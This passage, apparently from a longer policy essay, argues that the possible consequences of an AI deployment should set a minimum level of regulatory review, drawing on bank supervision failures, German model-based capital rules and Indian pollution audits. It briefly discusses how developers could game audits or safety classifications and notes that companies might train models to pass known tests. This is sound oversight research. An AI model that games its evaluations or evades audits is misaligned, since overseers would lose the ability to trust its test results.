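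Astra is evidence that insiders sometimes act against their own commercial interests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating, and OpenAI tightened its controls before it was sure. Partly because of this, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. However, it did so within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, when a lenient rating would have been unusually embarrassing, and OpenAI itself decided which work was safe to resume.

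The best argument for letting insiders classify their products is that they know which tools an agent has, which customers will use it, and which tests it nearly failed. DeepMind's outside reviewers, by contrast, couldn't tell how widely the company meant to use its model internally. An outsider without this information may put a harmless product in the top class or miss a dangerous one.

Insiders can supply these facts without choosing the class. As in American banks under the 2011 guidance, the people who built the agent could describe it and run many of the tests, while a reviewer with no stake in the launch would decide how much more testing it needed. The product team would list the agent's permissions, its customers and the largest payment it could make. The reviewer could then check this list against the software and customer records, which is much easier than judging whether the team's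 overall impression of the danger is right.

A bank's validators are usually its employees too, so they aren't fully independent. The risk officer HBOS made redundant believed he lost his job because he did it well. Anthropic has some protections against this kind of pressure. The company must show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy, including to a board member if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. An employee who thought the company had underestimated an agent's reach would have someone to tell, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would usually still decide whether the assessment was good enough.

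## The argument for a minimum level of scrutiny set by consequence

Anyone who decides how closely to review an AI system, whether inside the company or outside it, has to decide how far a good file may shorten the review. A consequence floor is a minimum level of scrutiny that a favourable file cannot reduce. The argument for one has four premises:

1. Scrutiny is scarce, so a day that reviewers spend on one system is a day they can't spend on another.
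2. Reviewers can usually judge the consequence of a failure more reliably than its probability.
3. Documents that a developer writes about its own system are weak evidence that a failure is unlikely.
4. Reviewers who examine a system less because of its file also lose some of their chance to discover that the file is wrong.

The conclusion is that the consequences of a deployment should set the minimum level of scrutiny, and any problems reviewers find should add scrutiny above that minimum. Developers can reduce this additional scrutiny, but only with independently verified evidence. Each premise has exceptions, some of which affect how high the minimum should be.

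### Too many firms for an even split

The easiest premise to defend is that supervisors' time is scarce. In 2011 Ireland's central bank regulated more than 10,000 firms. *PRISM* (2011), a speech by its deputy governor, Elderfield, reported that its regulatory staff had grown from 385 at the end of 2009 to nearly 714. Even if all 714 had been front-line supervisors, an equal split would have given each firm about 16 working days a year. Elderfield said that this would leave too few people to understand the major firms well.

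The shortage of reviewers might ease in frontier AI if only a handful of companies needed a permanent team. The shortage is also a reason both for and against a minimum level of scrutiny. An agency with too few reviewers has to choose where they spend their time, but any day reserved for its most consequential system can't be spent on a smaller one with known faults. The shortage alone doesn't establish that the agency should choose by consequence.

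### Which estimate goes wrong more often

A tenfold error in the estimated consequence distorts the expected loss as much as a tenfold error in the estimated probability. The case for basing the minimum level of scrutiny on consequence therefore depends on which estimate is wrong more often and who can influence each one.

Low probabilities are very hard to check against experience. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a serious failure at 0.2%. To confirm that with 95% confidence from the operating record alone, reviewers would need about 1,500 years of failure-free operation, combined across comparable systems (0.998^1,500 ≈ 0.05). No AI product has a record close to that long, so the developer has to support the figure with tests and argument. Reviewers can check a system's reach and access much more directly.

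Reviewers can still misjudge consequence badly, as regulators did with Silicon Valley Bank and the 737 MAX. For harms that nobody has seen yet, consequence may be as much of a guess as probability. The premise holds best for ordinary facts about a system's reach and access, and only if reviewers check those facts themselves.

There is also good evidence that inspectors can use a rough idea of who is likely to cause trouble. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the rate of inspections at some industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections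 it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about the plants.

This is a strong argument against spreading reviewers evenly. Its implications for a minimum level of scrutiny set by consequence are less clear, because the comparison was with random inspections, not with inspections of the plants that could do the most damage. Plants also pollute every day, so an inspector can learn much from the last visit, whereas a catastrophic AI failure may never have happened before. Still, the study makes it hard to defend a minimum so high that reviewers have no time left to follow their suspicions.

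### What a firm's own estimates are worth

Before Ireland's banking crisis, its supervisors trusted well-presented banks, much as Britain's trusted HBOS. Elderfield quoted Patrick Honohan, who wrote a report on the crisis, as saying that supervisors checked banks' governance and risk models instead of assessing the risks independently. They were complacent about "well-governed banks". Recapitalising the banking sector cost taxpayers some €63 billion.

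In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) measured how far German banks understated their risks when they gained from doing so. From 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower was to default, and a lower estimate meant that they needed less capital. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for some years a company might have a loan from one bank whose estimate affected how much capital the bank needed and a loan from another whose estimate did not yet have that effect. Both banks were estimating the chance that this company would default within a year.

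Banks' estimates of default rates were 22–29% lower where they affected capital requirements, and the understatement was greatest where banks had the most to gain. If supervisors had used actual default rates instead, the capital required for all the loans under the new rules would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were no safer.

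The understatement could have happened without anyone entering a false number. Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new rules, and the understatement was worse for newly issued loans. Behn and colleagues think the rules changed banks' incentives, which made the models less accurate. AI developers' risk assessments could become less accurate in the same way if developers kept whichever tests and assumptions led to the shortest review.

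Supervisors had approved all of these models, so official approval of a method offers little protection. The gap between required capital and actual losses was also wider at banks that estimated both the chance of default and the size of their losses. Basing scrutiny on consequence is therefore no safer if the developer estimates the consequence.

But the German results also weaken the case for a high floor. An estimate that is a quarter too low is still informative, and a reviewer could adjust for the bias. Errors may be larger in AI, because banks had many past defaults to learn from, while developers have almost no record of catastrophic failures. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured how far AI developers' safety cases understate the risk.

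### Losing the chance to find the mistake

An agency that allows a launch because of a good file could still discover later that it was wrong. If it also reviews the system less because of the file, it is less likely to discover the mistake. Suppose each 20 days of review has an even chance of exposing a serious fault that the file doesn't mention. Eighty days would then give a 94% chance of exposing it, and 16 days only 43%. An agency that cut its review from 80 days to 16 would probably miss the fault. It might then cut the next review further, because it would have a clean review as well as a good file.

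Longer gaps between reviews have a similar effect. The FSA moved Northern Rock from a review every two years to one every three. If a fault is equally likely to arise at any time and a full review always finds it, that change raises the average time a fault goes undetected from 12 months to 18.

But people other than reviewers can also find mistakes. Members of the public rang the FCA about London Capital & Finance, and the interest rates on German loans reflected risk that was missing from the banks' estimates. An agency can keep a whistleblower line and some automatic checks while it cuts expensive reviews. These would help least with a model that only its developer uses, because there are no customers to complain about it.

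Closer attention doesn't guarantee action either. Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reported that MP Michael Fallon asked the FSA's leaders why they had done nothing if they had known for two years that Northern Rock's business model was "extreme".

### A minimum, with probability above it

A consequence floor sets a minimum depth of review that applies however low the estimated probability of failure, but reviewers can still do more when failure looks more likely. Two assistants with equal reach get the same minimum review, and if reviewers find that one leaks private data, it gets more. Varma's objection to focusing on high-impact firms "regardless of probability of failure" therefore doesn't apply to the floor.

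APRA's tiers and stages work in much the same way. Ireland's current system also has such a minimum, because supervisors have a set level of contact each year with key people at the firms under continuous supervision.

A minimum level of scrutiny can be nearly worthless if it requires the wrong things. After Northern Rock, the FSA gave high-impact firms a "compulsory and irreducible" schedule, according to Compliance Monitor's *Enhanced supervision now business as usual*. The schedule consisted of one meeting a year with senior managers about strategy and another with the external auditors, supported by papers such as board reports. HBOS had already shown how little supervisors might learn from meetings. The FSA's internal auditors had also found that Northern Rock's supervisors failed to press its managers about how changing markets could hurt the business, according to the announcement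 on Mondo Visione. Requiring a minimum number of supervisors would not by itself have corrected that failure.

The Indian experiment points to the same weakness. In an earlier version of their paper, Duflo and colleagues describe the extra visits as raising inspections to the prescribed minimum. Plants became more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for a violation, but the effect on more consequential outcomes was weaker. An AI agency should therefore define its minimum level of scrutiny by what reviewers must do. For example, it could require them to re-run a sample of the developer's tests, run some of their own, and try to defeat the safeguards on the version that customers use.

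### Dividing 100 reviewer-days

A hypothetical example shows the benefits and drawbacks of a minimum level of scrutiny. An agency has 100 days of review time to divide among three systems. System A's developer has submitted excellent documentation that makes a failure look ten times less likely than it is. System B's documentation is poor and makes the system look worse than it is.

| System | Loss from a failure | True chance of failure | Chance suggested by the file |
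|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 million | 2% | 0.2% |
| B | $50 million | 10% | 20% |
| C | $5 million | 5% | 5% |

The true expected losses are $20 million for A, $5 million for B and $0.25 million for C. Calculated from the figures in the files, they are $2 million, $10 million and $0.25 million. The agency could divide its days in proportion to either set of expected losses, or use the size of the loss alone.

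| How the agency divides its days | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss × true probability | 79 | 20 | 1 |
| Loss × probability in the files | 16 | 82 | 2 |
| Loss alone | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Half by loss alone, half by loss × probability in the files | 56 | 43 | 1 |

Nobody can use the first rule, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Under the last rule, the agency reserves 50 days to guarantee a minimum level of scrutiny and divides them according to loss alone, so A gets 47 of them whatever its file contains.

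Reviewers would spend those 47 days first, partly on the evidence behind the 0.2% figure. If the evidence seems to hold up, most of the other 50 days go to B, and A ends up with a total of 56. If the reviewers conclude that A's chance of failure is really 2%, A gets 33 of those 50 days, for a total of 80. A's developer can therefore shorten A's review by about 24 days, but only after reviewers have checked its claim.

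Suppose that every 20 days of review halve a system's remaining expected loss. The table shows the total expected loss left across all three systems, in millions of dollars. In two of the cases, A's file is accurate and its chance of failure is 0.2%. B's true chance is 10% in the first of these and 20%, as its file suggests, in the second. The last row uses a smaller floor that reserves only 25 days, giving a split of 36/62/2.

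| How the agency divides its days | A's file is wrong | A's file is accurate | Both files are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss × probability in the files | 11.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Loss alone | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| 50 days reserved | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 25 days reserved | 6.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

When A's file is wrong, the 50-day floor cuts the remaining loss from $11.9 million to $4.3 million, even if the reviewers never notice the error and keep relying on the file for the other 50 days.

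When A's file is accurate, allocating days according to the true expected losses would give 28 days to A, 69 to B and 3 to C. The floor gives A 56 days, twice as many. In this case, the floor doesn't increase the expected loss compared with trusting the files, because B's file overstates its risk and trusting it would give B too many days. If both files are accurate, the floor leaves $2.8 million of expected loss instead of $2.0 million.

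The 50-day floor saves $7.6 million if the files are wrong in this way and costs $0.8 million if they are right, so it is worth having if the chance that they are wrong is more than about one in ten. The 25-day floor costs almost nothing when the files are right and still prevents much of the damage when A's file is wrong. An agency with good reason to trust files should probably lower its floor before it considers abolishing it.

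Dividing the days by loss alone does badly when both files are accurate, because it ignores probability and gives B only five days despite its serious problems.

These results depend heavily on the size of A's error. If A's developer had understated its risk by only a quarter, as some German banks did, and B's file had been accurate, relying on the files would have given 74/25/1. That is so close to the ideal 79/20/1 that a floor would hardly matter. A floor protects against files that are badly wrong about the most consequential systems.

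### Fairness to careful developers

A careful developer gets the same minimum review as a careless rival with equal reach, which can seem unfair. The cost is minor for the largest companies, since a $600,000 audit is about 0.1% of $500 million, the revenue at which American state laws impose most of their duties. Delay may hurt more, especially if a competitor launches first, but agencies could reduce it by starting the review well before the planned release. The careful developer's review should also be shorter overall, because reviewers will find fewer problems to follow up.

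The complaint is stronger from a small company whose product could do great harm, such as software for allocating donor organs. An audit might cost more than the product earns, so the minimum level of scrutiny could drive out small companies unless public money or an industry levy paid for the audits.

But lighter scrutiny for better documentation can also favour large companies, because they are more able to pay for it. In Germany, only the largest banks could afford the risk-management systems that the new rules required. Those banks then increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the old method.

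### Why anyone would still write a good safety case

If a safety case can't reduce the minimum review, developers may put less effort into writing one. But it can still help them get permission to deploy, and a clear one lets reviewers spend their time testing instead of working out what the system does. In the example, a claim is worth 24 days to A's developer only if it survives checking, which gives the developer an incentive to write claims that outsiders can verify.

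Some loss of incentive may be welcome. The German rules gave banks a strong reason to produce low estimates of risk, and the banks produced them. An agency should want developers to work on making their systems safer, and rewarding persuasive writing may not achieve that.

A harder problem is that the rule can penalize developers for honesty. B's developer submitted a file that suggested a 20% chance of failure, and B got 43 days of review. If the file had suggested 2% and the agency had accepted that without checking, B would have got about 18. Developers may notice this and stop writing down what worries them. The agency could respond more mildly to problems that developers report themselves, much as the Federal Reserve's new principles do for banks that promptly start to fix a problem they find. But the agency can't ignore an admitted danger to encourage honesty, so some of this penalty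 will remain.

### Gaming the classification

If better documentation can't lower the minimum level of review, developers have more reason to argue that their system belongs in a lower consequence class. They could understate how many companies use it, describe a wide release as a limited trial, or split one product into several.

Splitting a system into smaller ones doesn't reduce total scrutiny if the agency divides its days in proportion to possible loss, because ten systems that could each cause a $100 million loss get as many days in total as one that could cause a $1,000 million loss. But if the agency uses a cut-off, such as a top class that starts at $500 million, all ten would escape that class. The agency should therefore add up the possible losses from products that share a model before it applies any cut-off.

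Under PRISM, the Central Bank of Ireland barred supervisors from lowering a firm's impact category and did not let firms appeal it. That made the system hard to game, but a firm in the wrong category had no formal way to complain. An AI agency might allow appeals based on checkable facts, such as a limit on payments that an outside tester had failed to get around.

If developers game the classification instead of the documentation, that is still an improvement as long as the facts behind the classification are easier to check. A false count of customers is easier to expose than an optimistic argument that a model won't deceive anyone. This advantage largely disappears for internal models, because the developer may be the only one who knows what they can access.

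### Random audits, outside testing and verified safeguards

The Indian results suggest that random audits are a poor way to reduce harm directly. They are more useful for finding out how far to trust files. If an agency examines only the files that look suspicious, it never learns how often the others are wrong. If it examines 30 randomly chosen polished files in depth and finds none seriously wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 9.5% are. That limit is close to the break-even point in the example, so finding none would be a good reason to lower the minimum level of scrutiny.

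Thirty audits at $1 million each would cost twice the American testing centre's current funding, and there may not be 30 comparable frontier systems. A cheaper option would be for auditors to pick individual claims at random from many files and re-run the tests behind them. This would catch false or careless results but miss dangers not mentioned in the files.

Pollution auditing offers promising evidence for outside testing. Industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. 3ie (2019), an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, describes an experiment in which researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck some of their reports. In the second year, the researchers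 added a bonus for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Two AI auditors could re-run a test and get the same answer but disagree about what it implied. Randomly assigning auditors would also require more qualified auditors than the AI field currently has. The basic lesson probably still applies, which is that a developer that chooses and pays its own tester has too much influence for the result to count as independent.

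Brundage and colleagues suggest other protections for AI audits. Auditors should be able to choose their own measures and run tests where the company can't watch, so that it doesn't learn to train its models to pass those tests. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

Developers could then earn credit for safeguards that passed such tests. A favourable result from a limited audit should earn little or none. A moderate audit would be a better basis for credit, partly because its auditors confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. The credit would have to expire soon, since Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

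These changes would answer most of the complaint about incentives and make the classification harder to game. They would also let careful developers shorten the part of the review that goes beyond the minimum.

### The objections that survive

No repair can stop an agency from sometimes spending too much time on a large, safe system. If A is safe, its reviewers may spend most of their 47 days confirming it while B's faults go unfixed. They may also start to treat the review as a formality. An agency can lower the minimum level of scrutiny as it learns how reliable files are, but at any given time it won't know which of its large systems are safe.

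A regulator may also come under pressure to abandon the minimum level of scrutiny whenever a small system fails. The Central Bank of Ireland expected such pressure under PRISM, its supervision framework, and compared itself to a police force that doesn't take detectives off a special unit to patrol shops after every theft. That position is reasonable as long as the failures really are small and unconnected.

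Disagreement about the size of a catastrophe also remains a problem. Suppose someone persuades the agency that A could cause $1 trillion of harm instead of $1 billion. This barely affects the floor, because A already has 47 of the 50 reserved days. But in the other half of the calculation, even at a 0.2% chance of failure, A's expected loss would be $2 billion, against $10 million for B, so A would take nearly all the remaining days. Capping the loss at $1 billion in both halves prevents this.

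A cap doesn't help if the dispute is about whether A belongs in the top class. If sceptics are right that A could do only $10 million of damage, it should get 8 of the 50 reserved days, and B should get 38. Outside tests of A's abilities and access can narrow the dispute, but they can't show how likely people are to use A harmfully or how well the rest of society would cope. The agency has to judge both before it can divide its days.
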